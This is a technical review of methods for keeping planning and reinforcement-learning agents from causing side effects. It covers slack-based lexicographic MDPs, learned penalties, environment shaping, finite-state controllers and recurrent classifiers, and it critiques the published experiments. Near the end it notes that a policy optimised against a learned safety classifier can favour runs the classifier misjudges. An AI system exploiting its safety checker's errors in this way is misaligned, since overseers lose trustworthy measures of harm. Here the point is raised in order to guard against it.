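Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) keep the side-effect penalty separate from the cost of the task because the two may have different units, such as minutes and cleaning bills. The agent gives the task priority and reduces the penalty only as far as it can while keeping the loss on the task within the slack $\delta$ that the user accepts. The model is called a lexicographic MDP because it ranks objectives the way words are ordered in a dictionary, where the second letters matter only if the first letters are the same. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) introduced the version with slack in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* and tested it on a semi-autonomous driving problem.

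The planner first computes $Q_1(s,a)$, the best value the agent can still reach on its task after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then keeps only the actions that are close to the best one:

$$A_2(s) = \Big\{a : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \eta\Big\}, \qquad \eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

Among the policies that use only these actions, it chooses the one with the lowest side-effect penalty. An agent that gives up at most $\eta$ at each step loses at most $\eta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\ldots) = \delta$ over the whole run, so it always stays within the user's limit.

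Users may not know how much slack to allow. For penalties on single steps, Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. Their algorithm solves the task, deletes every action that has a side effect, solves the task again and takes the difference in value. If the car's only route leads through three puddles and every splash is a side effect, driving slowly through all three lowers the value by 3 without discounting, so the slack is 3. If the agent can't finish its task without the deleted actions, no slack is large enough to avoid all side effects, and the user has to choose the slack.

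### Learning the penalty from feedback

The agent does not know the penalty at first. It can ask a person for the exact penalty of randomly chosen state-action pairs, or only whether the person approves of them. The person can also correct the agent while it works or demonstrate the task, and the agent can explore in a simulator. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the penalty for state-action pairs that nobody has judged.

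Saisubramanian and colleagues tested several types of feedback on five box-pushing and five driving problems, on 15 by 15 grids, with a penalty of 5 for mild side effects and 10 for severe ones. Corrections required the least feedback. Random queries and strict approval reduced side effects considerably with 500 samples. Demonstrations worked less reliably because they contain no information about states the demonstrator never visits, and because the agent treats every difference between the demonstrator's actions and its own policy as a sign of a side effect.

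The method assumes that side effects correlate with features of the agent's state, as Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) state in an early version of the work, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*.

### Missing features and conflicting feedback

The 2022 study tested what happens when this assumption fails. In the box-pushing problem, the experimenters left out the surface type, so the random forest's only input was whether the agent was pushing the box. In the driving problem, they left out puddles and pedestrians, so its only input was the car's speed. The agent became worse at avoiding side effects in both problems.

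The feedback conflicts because the same input now comes with different penalties. Suppose a rug covers one fifth of the floor, and a person judging pushes all over the room gives a penalty of 10 when the box is pushed over the rug and 0 otherwise. The best prediction from "pushing" alone is the average, 2, for every push, so the agent has no reason to steer around the rug. In the driving problem, fast driving also gets an average penalty, so the agent has as much reason to slow down on a dry road as at a puddle.

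More feedback does not help, because it only makes the average more precise. Memory would not necessarily help either, because each side effect in this test still follows from a single step. The planner's state still contains the agent's position, and rugs and puddles don't move, so a table of penalties by position would remove the conflict. But that table would be useless in a new layout, and the 2020 version of the experiment trained the agent on one grid and tested it on five with different puddles. The test therefore measures the effect of a missing feature, which is only one of the reasons a penalty can seem to depend on history.

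A penalty for the third splash causes the same kind of conflict even if the state includes every puddle. Saisubramanian and colleagues' method cannot handle such penalties, which they leave to future work.

### Changing the environment instead

For side effects that the agent can't learn about or can't avoid, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose environment shaping. A person changes the surroundings so that the agent's usual behaviour does less harm. The procedure works as follows:

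1. The agent plans for its task alone and shows the person some sample runs.
2. The person estimates the side-effect penalty of this behaviour and stops if it is low enough.
3. Otherwise, the person picks the change with the greatest net benefit.
4. The agent plans again in the changed environment. The person undoes the change if the agent can no longer finish its task within the slack, or if the side effects have not decreased.

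The net benefit of a change $\omega$ is

$$U(\omega) = R_N(\pi,E) - R_N(\pi,E_\omega) - C(\omega)$$

where $R_N(\pi,E)$ is the penalty for following policy $\pi$ in environment $E$, $E_\omega$ is the environment after the change, and $C(\omega)$ is the cost of making it. The process repeats until the penalty is low enough, the person runs out of changes to try, or no change is worth its cost. It never ends with more side effects than at the start, but it may not reach the level the person wanted.

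This formula assigns the penalty to a whole policy, so the penalty can depend on history. The person has to evaluate that history, but the agent does not have to plan with it. Suppose the car's only route leads through three puddles and the third fast crossing has a penalty of 10. Filling in one puddle at a cost of 2 removes the entire penalty, for a net benefit of 8. The car can then keep its policy without counting fast crossings.

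The box-pushing test had a rug, a vase and 24 possible changes to the environment, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving the vase into a corner. The agent had no slack. After watching at most five runs and trying up to six changes, the simulated helper found one that prevented the side effects without altering the agent's policy. A version of the helper that first discarded similar changes and tried at most three did about as well.

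The driving test used potholes on a 25 by 15 grid, with 25% slack. The helper could fill in potholes or lower the speed limit, everywhere or in certain zones. A helper who considered every option prevented all side effects after watching ten runs. A helper who considered only four options reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them.

An agent that learned from feedback failed in both tests, but its state contained neither the rug nor the potholes, so the comparison is biased towards shaping. None of the penalties depended on a count or a share, so the tests do not show how well people can judge a history-dependent penalty from a few sample runs. Shaping requires someone who controls the environment, and Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that permanent changes can interfere with other tasks and agents.

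### Fitting a controller to labelled runs

Srivastava and colleagues' method, controller-assisted safe planning, gives the agent a memory learned from examples. The examples are complete runs that a person has labelled as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. In the experiments, the agent produced these runs by following its original policy with occasional random actions.

As with reward machines, the designer supplies a labelling function, here one that translates each step into a few yes-or-no facts. The driving problem has four: whether the car is in a puddle with pedestrians nearby, whether it is in a puddle without them, whether it is driving fast, and whether it has reached the goal. The agent doesn't know which combinations are harmful, but the designer has to suspect that puddles and pedestrians matter. If the labelling function omitted puddles, the labels would conflict,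 as they did in the test with missing features.

The memory is a finite-state controller, a machine with a fixed number of nodes. When it is in node $u$ and reads the facts $\sigma$, it moves to node $u'$ with probability $p(u' \mid u,\sigma)$. It produces output only at the end of the run, when it moves to a final node and outputs side-effect category $c$ with probability $q(c \mid u,\sigma)$.

The training data contain the facts at each step and the final label, but not the node the controller should be in at each step. The expectation-maximisation algorithm handles such missing information by alternating between two calculations:

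- With the current probabilities, it works out how likely each node is at each step of each run, given everything observed in that run, including the label. One pass forwards through the run and one pass backwards are enough.
- It treats these likelihoods as fractional counts and re-estimates the probabilities from them.

For the moves between nodes, the second calculation is

$$p(n \mid m,\sigma) = \frac{\text{expected moves from } m \text{ to } n \text{ on reading } \sigma}{\text{expected times in } m \text{ on reading } \sigma}$$

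For example, if the expected number of times the controller reads "fast, puddle, no pedestrians" in node 2 is 40, and it moves to node 3 in an expected 30 of those cases, the new probability of that move is 0.75. Each round makes the observed labels at least as likely as before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally best. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (Srivastava, 2023), the thesis behind the paper, therefore describes ten random starts. The passes take time proportional to $RM^2T$ for $R$ runs of $T$ steps and $M$ nodes. For 300 runs of 40 steps and seven nodes, that is about 588,000 elementary operations per round, which a computer does almost instantly.

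The table gives the share of test runs that controllers of different sizes classified correctly.

| Nodes | Box-pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 69.0% | 74.3% |
| 7 | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| 8 | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| 9 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

The experimenters used 75 training runs and 305 test runs for box-pushing. For driving, where the runs are longer and the rule is more complicated, they used 300 training runs and 1,155 test runs. They chose controllers with eight nodes for box-pushing and seven for driving, the smallest that reached about 90% accuracy with similar results for all three categories. Larger controllers took longer to train. A nine-node driving controller with 16 combinations of facts has 1,296 transition probabilities to learn from 300 labels, although many of those combinations never occur.

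The accuracies are probably a little too high. According to the pseudocode in Srivastava's thesis, the program kept whichever of the ten controllers did best on the test runs. The experimenters then chose the controller size using the same results. A third set of runs, not used for either choice, would have given a fairer estimate.

### Planning with limits on side effects

The planner builds an augmented model with the controller node as the memory. Because the controller can move between nodes at random, the transition probabilities are

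$$P(u',s' \mid u,s,a) = T(s,a,s')\; p(u' \mid u,\sigma)$$

where $\sigma$ are the facts about the step from $s$ to $s'$. If the puddles and pedestrians stay where they are, seven nodes turn the car's 450 states into 3,150 pairs.

Srivastava and colleagues then solve the linear program for occupancy measures, with a variable $y(u,s,a)$ for each node, state and action. They add a limit $\alpha_c$ on each category of side effect and a single limit on the total loss:

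$$\sum_{u,s,a} y(u,s,a) \sum_{s'} P(u_\bot,s' \mid u,s,a)\, q(c \mid u,\sigma) \le \alpha_c$$

$$V^* - \sum_{u,s,a} r(s,a)\, y(u,s,a) \le \delta$$

Here $u_\bot$ is the final node and $V^*$ is the best value for the task alone. The first sum adds up the ways a run can end that the controller assigns to category $c$. If the controller misclassifies some runs, the program enforces the wrong limit.

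The first limit is also looser than it seems, because the occupancy measure is discounted and the controller reports a side effect only on the last step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and runs of 40 steps, each side effect counts as about 0.68 of one. A limit of 10% then allows side effects in almost 15% of runs. The discounting makes no difference when the limit is zero, as in the main experiments.

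### Results at different levels of slack

The experimenters simulated each finished policy 10,000 times. They compared their method with the ranked objectives of the 2022 study, using both a learned penalty and a perfect model of the penalty. The table gives the share of runs with any side effect, and its column for ranked objectives shows results with the perfect model. "Single step" marks side effects that the paper treats as Markovian. "Whole run" marks the rules about 25% of the rug and 25% of the route.

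| Task and rule | Original policy | Ranked objectives, 15–25% slack | Learned memory, 15% slack | Learned memory, 20% and 25% slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing, single step | 97% | 97% | no solution | 0 |
| Box-pushing, whole run | 97% | 97–98% | no solution | 0 |
| Driving, single step | 100% | 100% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Driving, whole run | 100% | 99% | 0 | 0 |

If a policy causes no side effects in 10,000 runs in a simulated grid, its true rate of side effects in that grid is very likely below 0.03%.

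The lack of a solution at 15% slack is probably due to the cost of wrapping the box in a protective sheet, which is 5. If this is the lowest-cost way to protect the rug, and the task itself has a cost between 25 and 33, then 20% slack is enough to cover the sheet and 15% is not. The single-step version, whose controller has four nodes, has no solution at 15% slack either, so a more detailed memory may not have made a difference.

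### Slack spread over states

Ranked objectives did badly even on single-step side effects, for which they were designed, so the cause must be something other than memory. Srivastava and colleagues trace the problem to the formula $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$, which divides the slack among all the states. At a discount factor of 0.99, a total slack of 5 becomes 0.05 per state. The agent can therefore never choose an action that costs 5 more than the best one, even if it would do so only once and the user has accepted that much extra cost. The linear program limits only the total, so its agent can use all 5 on the sheet.

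Two box-pushing grids, one of 4 by 1 cells and the other of 4 by 2, illustrate this. The slack is exactly 5 in both. The agent with the linear program wraps the box without causing side effects, but the agent with ranked objectives can't wrap it, even with a perfect model of the penalty.

In the driving problem the rule is even stricter. A car that always drives fast pays 1 per move, so its discounted cost is always less than $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the slack is a fraction $f$ of that cost, then

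$$\eta = (1-\gamma)\, f\, V_{\text{cost}} < f$$

At 25% slack, the car may therefore give up less than 0.25 at any step. Driving slowly through a puddle instead of fast gives up exactly 1, so the car can never slow down, whatever the discount factor. It can only look for a drier route that gives up almost nothing.

By this calculation, the cars in the 2022 study shouldn't have been able to slow down either, because the slack was typically within 15% of the task's cost. Yet their side effects decreased. Perhaps the cars found other routes, or the program applied the slack differently from the published formula. Srivastava and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy.

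The paper concludes from the whole-run results that ranked objectives also fail because of history. That is true in principle, but the experiments don't demonstrate it, because the slack formula alone could have produced the same failures. A fairer test would give both methods the same limit on the total loss and vary only the memory.

The single-step box-pushing comparison is also confounded, because the listed state features don't include whether the box is wrapped, and only the controller can remember it. The single-step driving test doesn't have this problem, and the agent with ranked objectives still failed in every run.

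### How much memory the tests needed

Srivastava and colleagues justify the learned controller partly by saying that adding the full history to the state may make planning intractable. They do not measure this, as the paper includes no planner with exact memory and reports no planning times. Srivastava's thesis adds only the time needed to train the controllers.

A rough calculation suggests that exact memory was feasible for the driving task. For routes of up to 40 steps, the 25% rule needs 71 memory values. One more value can record that the car has splashed a pedestrian, which counts as severe whatever happens later. The augmented model then has $450 \times 72 = 32{,}400$ states, about ten times as many as with the learned controller. With eight actions, the linear program has 259,200 variables, which is large but manageable for an ordinary solver because each state has few successors.

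For the box-pushing task, exact memory can be much larger. Suppose the rug has 20 cells. The planner has to remember which cells are dirty only until the sixth gets dirty, when the side effect becomes severe and stays severe. Memory therefore needs 21,700 values for the sets of up to five dirty cells, plus one for "severe". With 50,625 combinations of positions for the agent and the box, the augmented model has up to 1.1 billion states, compared with 405,000 for a controller of eight nodes. A rug of 40 cells has more than 1.2 billion relevant sets, even before counting positions. Many of these combinations can't occur, but the worry about exact memory is reasonable here.

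However, the main experiments set the limits for both mild and severe side effects to zero. The planner then doesn't need to know how much of the rug is dirty, only whether any of it is. Three memory values are enough for the box-pushing task:

- The rug is clean and the box is unwrapped.
- The rug is clean and the box is wrapped.
- The rug is dirty.

An exact model for this objective has only three times as many states as the original, which is fewer than the controller produces.

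In the driving task, the original policy caused a severe side effect in every run by driving fast through a puddle near pedestrians. A car without memory can prevent severe side effects by slowing down at those puddles, and mild ones by slowing down at the others. Memory could still save time, because the 25% rule allows some fast crossings. The published results don't show whether it did, since they give the side effects for each level of slack but not how long the resulting routes took.

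Memory matters more when the limits are above zero, because the planner has to distinguish mild side effects from severe ones. Srivastava tests this at 15% slack, with limits from 10% upwards. In the box-pushing task, controllers with four or six nodes did poorly at some of the limits, and eight nodes gave the best results overall. In the driving task, five nodes produced no solution at two of the three settings, seven worked best, and nine did worse because the controller overfitted its training runs. These experiments come closest to showing the value of a better memory, but they include no exact planner for comparison, so they don't show how far the best controllers fall short of one.

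According to the paper, the chosen controllers avoided all side effects in these tests. For box-pushing, this is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that there is no solution with 15% slack and a limit of zero, because a policy without side effects would satisfy that limit. The side effects may have only stayed within the limits. If the task has a cost of 30, 15% slack is 4.5, which is enough to wrap the box in 90% of runs. Alternatively, errors in the learned controller may have ruled out a harmless policy.

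Eight nodes can correctly classify over 91% of box-pushing runs, even though the exact rule may need thousands of memory values. This may be because counting the box's steps on the rug is enough for most of these runs. The training and test runs come from the original policy with occasional random actions, so they probably stay close to the shortest route. On such a route the box seldom crosses the same cell twice, so the number of steps on the rug nearly equals the number of dirty cells. With a rug of 20 cells, a count from zero to six would be enough, which requires only seven memory values. The paper doesn't give the rug's size, but its accuracy figures rise sharply between six and eight nodes, which is consistent with this explanation.

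If this is right, the controller has learned a shortcut that works for ordinary runs. It would overestimate the damage if the agent pushed the box back and forth over one cell. Test runs with repeated crossings would show whether this happens.

The reverse error is more dangerous. A planner searches for runs that score well on its objective and that the controller classifies as harmless, so it can choose the very runs that the controller misclassifies. An accuracy of 91.4% means about 26 errors in 305 test runs, but the error rate could be much higher among the runs a planner prefers. Simulations confirmed that this did not happen in the experiments with zero limits. A designer who uses the method elsewhere would need to repeat that check and add any misclassified runs to the training data.

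### Later work

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which cites the controller paper, tests explicit and implicit feedback in four simulated domains with both avoidable and unavoidable side effects. The paper reports that its method reduces both kinds of side effects with relatively few samples.

Low and colleagues object to adding history to the state because the change may introduce new risks and require a lot of new data and testing, a concern separate from the state's size. Srivastava and colleagues make a similar argument for keeping the controller separate from the original model, although their planner still combines the two. Low and colleagues also criticise earlier methods for storing policies in tables, which limits them to small, discrete problems. Their own method uses neural networks for the policy and recurrent networks to classify the runs.

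## Experiments with recurrent networks as memory

Positions, speeds and temperatures can take any value in a range, so a planner that lists states can't handle them directly. Low and colleagues (2023) handle them with neural networks, one that classifies whole runs and another that chooses the actions.

### A network that reads whole runs

A recurrent network reads a run one step at a time and keeps a list of numbers $h$, which it updates by

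$$h_{t+1} = f_w(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

This has the same form as the memory update in an augmented model, but the network learns the rule through training, which sets the parameters $w$ so that the final output matches the labels. After the last step, the network outputs the probability $\hat C_i(\tau)$ that the run $\tau$ belongs to side-effect category $i$. Low and colleagues use gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common design that learns how much of the old $h$ to keep at each step. To collect the labelled data, they train a policy on the task alone and save the runs it produces during training.

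The policy, with parameters $\theta$, should maximise the expected reward $J_R(\theta)$ while the share of runs in category $i$ stays below a limit $d_i$. Low and colleagues combine the two aims with Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable prices $\lambda_i \ge 0$:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) - \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat C_i(\tau)] - d_i\big)$$

Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy in the direction that improves the whole expression at the current penalty weights. The second raises each weight if its category is above the limit and lowers it towards zero otherwise.

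### Two estimates of the gradient

To update the policy, the algorithm needs the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[\hat C_i(\tau)]$, which shows how the share of bad runs responds to small changes in $\theta$. One estimate treats the classifier as a black box. The probability of a run is

$$P_\theta(\tau) = b_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $b_0$ gives the starting probabilities. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla\log P$,

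$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat C_i] = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)\,\hat C_i(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat C_i(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting and transition probabilities drop out because they don't contain $\theta$. Subtracting the constant $d_i$ from $\hat C_i(\tau)$ leaves the expectation unchanged and reduces the noise:

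$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat C_i] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat C_i(\tau)-d_i\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\hat C_i(\tau)-d_i$ is the same for every step of a run, so after a bad run, training makes every action in that run less likely, including actions that had nothing to do with the side effect. Low and colleagues call this over-correction.

The estimate is still correct on average. Suppose the agent turns left or right at some point with equal probability, and the choice has no effect on the side effect. Both turns are then equally common in bad runs, so the corrections cancel over many runs. They may not cancel in a small batch. If a batch contains four bad runs, the agent turns the same way in all four one time in eight. Longer runs contain more of these harmless choices, and each adds noise to the estimate.

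The other estimate, the pathwise one, differentiates through the classifier and the transition model. It separates chance from the policy by drawing all the random numbers in advance:

$$a_t = \mu_\theta(s_t) + \sigma_\theta(s_t)\,\epsilon_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = \mu_T(s_t,a_t) + \sigma_T(s_t,a_t)\,\xi_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the spread of the action or the next state. With the noise $\epsilon$ and $\xi$ fixed, the whole run is a smooth function of $\theta$, and the chain rule gives

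$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat C_i] = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\xi}\left[\sum_t\left(\frac{\partial \hat C_i}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial \hat C_i}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}\right)\right]$$

Each step now has its own weight. If the agent enters a dirty zone at step 12, a small change to its action at step 11 can alter the classifier's output, while a change at step 30 may make no difference. Training can then correct the action at step 11 without changing the one at step 30.

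This estimate requires a transition model that the algorithm can differentiate. For discrete states and actions, Low and colleagues replace the random choice with a smooth approximation. The gradient shrinks when the classifier is very confident, because the slope of an output probability $p$ with respect to the network's last internal score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$. A policy whose runs are all clearly bad therefore gets almost no guidance. Low and colleagues use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the classifier during training, to keep its outputs away from 0 and 1. They also start with a non-zero $\lambda$ so that the policy doesn't settle early on into a region where the classifier is very confident.

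### Grid tests with single-step side effects

The main gridworld table in the 2023 study concerns Markovian side effects, so it provides no evidence about memory. The classifier in these tests is an ordinary network that takes one state-action pair as input. It needed about 1,700 samples for box-pushing and 3,500 for driving. The table below gives the average reward and side-effect penalty, with the same penalties of 5 and 10 as in the 2022 study.

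| Method | Box-pushing: reward | Box-pushing: penalty | Driving: reward | Driving: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked objectives | −30.43 | 0.76 | −26.59 | 8.24 |
| Black-box gradient | −28.29 | 59.00 | −28.10 | 5.10 |
| Pathwise gradient | −26.80 | 0.30 | −25.78 | 2.97 |

The black-box method failed at box-pushing, where side effects occur only while the agent is pushing the box. Low and colleagues attribute the failure to over-correction. In the driving task, the penalties vary so much (standard deviations between 6.6 and 8.8) that the ranking is uncertain. For history-dependent side effects on a grid, Low and colleagues state only that the pathwise method met the limits better than the other two.

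### Navigation and heating

Results have been published for two history-dependent tests, a navigation task that limits steps in a dirty zone and a heating task that limits consecutive warm steps in a server room. For each task, the classifier learned from nearly 200,000 labelled runs and reached about 99% accuracy. The target was for at least 95% of runs to have no side effect. Low and colleagues trained each policy five times and checked its runs against the true rule, not the classifier.

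| Method | Navigation | Heating |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | side effects in almost every run | target never met |
| Black-box gradient | lower reward, target never met | no convergence in any training run |
| Pathwise gradient | target almost always met | target met in most training runs |

In the navigation task, the shortest path leads through the dirty zone. A policy trained with the pathwise gradient first learned this path, which raised the penalty weight $\lambda$. After about 500 rounds of training, the policy had learned a path around the zone.

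The two gradient methods differ in how they assign blame within a run, but also in that only the pathwise method uses the transition model. A designer without such a model can't use the pathwise method, however much better it performs.

### Policies that see only the present state

The classifier in the 2023 study has a memory, but the policy chooses its action from the present state alone. Such a policy can't be optimal in general, as the puddle example showed. A better classifier would not help, because the classifier's memory is not an input to the policy.

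The two tasks hardly test this weakness. In the heating task, a run is clean if the server room is never too warm for two steps in a row. An agent can keep a run clean using only the current temperature, by cooling the room before the next step whenever it is too warm. In the navigation task, an agent can avoid having to count anything by going around the dirty zone.

The agent could use memory after a side effect has occurred, because each run counts only once toward the target and further warm steps in that run make no difference. But this affects at most 5% of the runs of a policy that meets the target.

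### Giving the policy the network's memory

The missing information is already available, because the classifier can compute $h_t$ at every step while the agent acts. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, pass it to the policy. Their network also outputs a probability $p_t$ at every step, which depends on $s_t$, $h_t$ and $a_t$, and the probability that the whole run is safe is the product of these. The limit is then

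$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t p_t\Big] \ge d$$

A product is awkward for standard methods, which need a sum over steps. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the limit holds whenever

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\log p_t\Big] \le -\log d$$

This is a constrained MDP with the cost $-\log p_t$ at each step. The pair $(s,h)$ replaces the augmented state $(s,m)$, and the network supplies both the memory and the penalty. The training method does not require a transition model.

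The replacement limit can be much stricter than the original. Suppose the product is 1 for a clean run and $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009, for a bad one. With $d = 0.9$, the right-hand side is about 0.105, so at most $0.105/7 = 1.5\%$ of runs may be bad, although the designer accepted 10%. Even a clean run can nearly reach the limit, since 1,000 steps with $p_t = 0.9999$ at each give a total cost of 0.1.

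Low and Kumar tested their method on nine tasks, with about 400,000 labelled runs for each and a target of 90% safe runs. In one, a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps must stay below a threshold. In others, an agent rewarded for circling quickly may spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safety zone. The classifiers were 97–99% accurate, and the agents learned safe policies with good rewards. A version that adjusted $\lambda$ using the original limit instead of the stricter one missed the target in every robot task, so the stricter limit seems to have helped.

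To measure the value of memory, Low and Kumar also trained agents whose policy and value estimates did not receive $h$. The agents with $h$ did better in three tasks (Walker, Hopper and Car-Circle), but those without it did decently in almost all. Low and Kumar suggest that the present state often contains enough information about the past. For example, a robot that is moving fast now has usually been moving fast for a while. A policy therefore loses less without memory when the present state predicts the relevant history well, and a designer can't tell how well it does from the wording of the limit.

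### Fewer labels

Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, reduce the number of labels. Their method assumes that a violation can't be undone. The probability that a run is still acceptable can then only fall as the run gets longer, and each step is charged for the drop it causes:

$$\hat P^{\Delta}_t = \frac{\hat P(\text{acceptable up to } t)}{\hat P(\text{acceptable up to } t-1)}, \qquad \text{cost}_t = -\log \hat P^{\Delta}_t$$

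If the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.3 at one step, that step has a cost of about 1.1, while a step that leaves it at 0.9 has a cost of zero. This divides the cost of a run unevenly among its steps without a transition model. The assumption excludes rules such as the 25% limit on fast puddle driving, where a long dry stretch can undo a violation.

A small GRU with four hidden units per layer serves as the memory, and the policy takes its hidden state as input. Labels record whether a run has been acceptable so far, and they are given at checkpoints, every 20 steps in the longer tasks. If a run is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the labels place the violation between those two steps. As the policy changes, the method selects the runs whose estimated cost is most uncertain, requests labels for them and retrains the network.

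In eight tasks with simulated robots, retraining used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task, in addition to the existing data used for initial training. The average cost stayed below the hidden limit of 25 in all eight tasks. A simpler method, which learned a threshold and a cost for each state-action pair, exceeded the limit in five. In two timed tasks, the recurrent network and its retraining added only about 4% to the running time.

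These results are less informative about memory than they look. The hidden rule is a cap on the number of unsafe steps, so an exact memory would need only one counter with about 26 values. The labels record whether each run stayed within the limit, but the reported measure is the average number of unsafe steps. In the Walker task the average was 24.1, so many runs could have exceeded the limit of 25.

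One comparison method, TRPO-Sauté, is given the true costs and adds the remaining budget to the state, which serves as an exact memory. It got more reward than the learned memory in the Ant and HalfCheetah tasks, with fewer unsafe steps. In the two car tasks, it got less reward and exceeded the average limit. Because the two methods also use different training algorithms, these differences can't be attributed to memory alone.

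Low and colleagues (2025) also had a person label whether a running robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs, their method produced more acceptable runs than two alternatives. But a fall is usually visible in a single state, so this test shows that the method works with human labels, without showing that it can learn from labels that depend on a long history.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model of whole sequences on recorded runs, but it keeps the simpler kind of limit, a cap on the expected sum of per-step costs.

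### Explicit memory and learning speed

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) compare written and learned memories more directly, though for fairness rather than side effects. Whether it is fair to give the next item to one person depends on what everyone has received so far, so the objective depends on history, as a penalty for repeated harm does. They prove that a finite memory can track how well each person has done if and only if finite automata can, which is the same limit that applies to reward machines.

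In their main test, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with a probability of 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The reward at each step is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log(U_i+1)$$

where $U_i$ is the number of doughnuts that customer $i$ has received, and it is zero if the doughnut is wasted. The logarithm makes a customer's first doughnut worth more than the tenth. The agents differ in what they remember:

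- all five counts
- each count minus the smallest
- the counts, reset to zero whenever all are equal
- whatever a GRU learns to keep
- all five counts, with extra training examples

The last agent, FairQCM, uses the technique described earlier for reward machines, with up to 32 alternative sets of counts per step. It scored highest on fairness and learned fastest. The GRU agent did better than some of the agents with a written memory, and it quickly learned not to waste doughnuts. The ranking was similar in a lending task, in which a bank tries to give two groups equal numbers of loans.

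An exact memory therefore doesn't always make learning easier. The five counts can take about 97 million combinations within 100 steps, and an agent encounters only a few of them in training. The extra examples help because they cover combinations the agent hasn't encountered. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this effect, because FairQCM also trained on batches of 2,048 examples while the other agents with written memories used 64, and the GRU agent had a learning rate 20 times higher than theirs.

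*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a smaller memory for the same problem, in which older events count for less. If a doughnut's weight shrinks by a tenth at every step, a customer's total can never exceed 10, however long the shop stays open. The total can still take infinitely many values, so a planner that lists states would have to round it. This memory suits side effects that fade, such as annoyance, but not permanent ones, such as a broken vase.

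### States against labels

The table compares the exact memory for some of these rules with the data the learned memory needed. The memory sizes are upper limits derived from the rules.

| Rule | Exact memory | Labelled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a dirty zone, three categories | 5 values | about 200,000 |
| Consecutive warm steps, three categories | 7 values | about 200,000 |
| At most 3 of the last 20 steps outside a zone | 1,161 values | about 400,000 |
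| Average speed over the last 50 steps | 49 earlier speeds | about 400,000 |
| Total of at most 25 unsafe steps | about 26 values | 2,700–5,800, plus initial training data |

The exact memory was small enough to use in all of these cases. A neural policy also doesn't need a table of memory values, because it can take a counter or a list of recent speeds as extra inputs. A designer who knows the rule should therefore supply the memory directly, even in a continuous world. The labels are useful for learning a rule that nobody has written down.

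Labelling runs by hand can be slow. In the main experiments, programs applied the rule to produce the labels, but a person would need more than 3,300 hours to label 200,000 runs at one minute each. The controllers of Srivastava and colleagues needed far fewer labelled runs, but the grids were small and a designer had already listed the relevant facts.

The designer also loses the guarantees of a finite model. For an augmented MDP with limits, a linear program finds the best policy or proves that none exists. Training with Lagrange multipliers can be expected to reach, at best, a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy. If training doesn't converge, as happened with the black-box gradient in the heating task, the designer can't tell whether the limit is impossible to meet or the training failed. The bound that Low and colleagues (2025) prove for their use of Jensen's inequality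 doesn't help much here, because it contains a factor that reaches about 600,000 if a single step in a run has the lowest score their network allows. They describe the bound as a worst-case diagnostic.

As with a finite-state controller, the policy may favour runs that the classifier misjudges. The pathwise method makes this more likely because it follows the classifier's gradient towards runs with better scores, whether or not those runs are cleaner. Checks against the true rule showed that the navigation policies did not exploit such errors much. Outside a simulator there is no true rule to check against, so the designer has to keep collecting labels for the new policy's runs. Retraining can correct a mistake only after the agent has produced runs that contain it.
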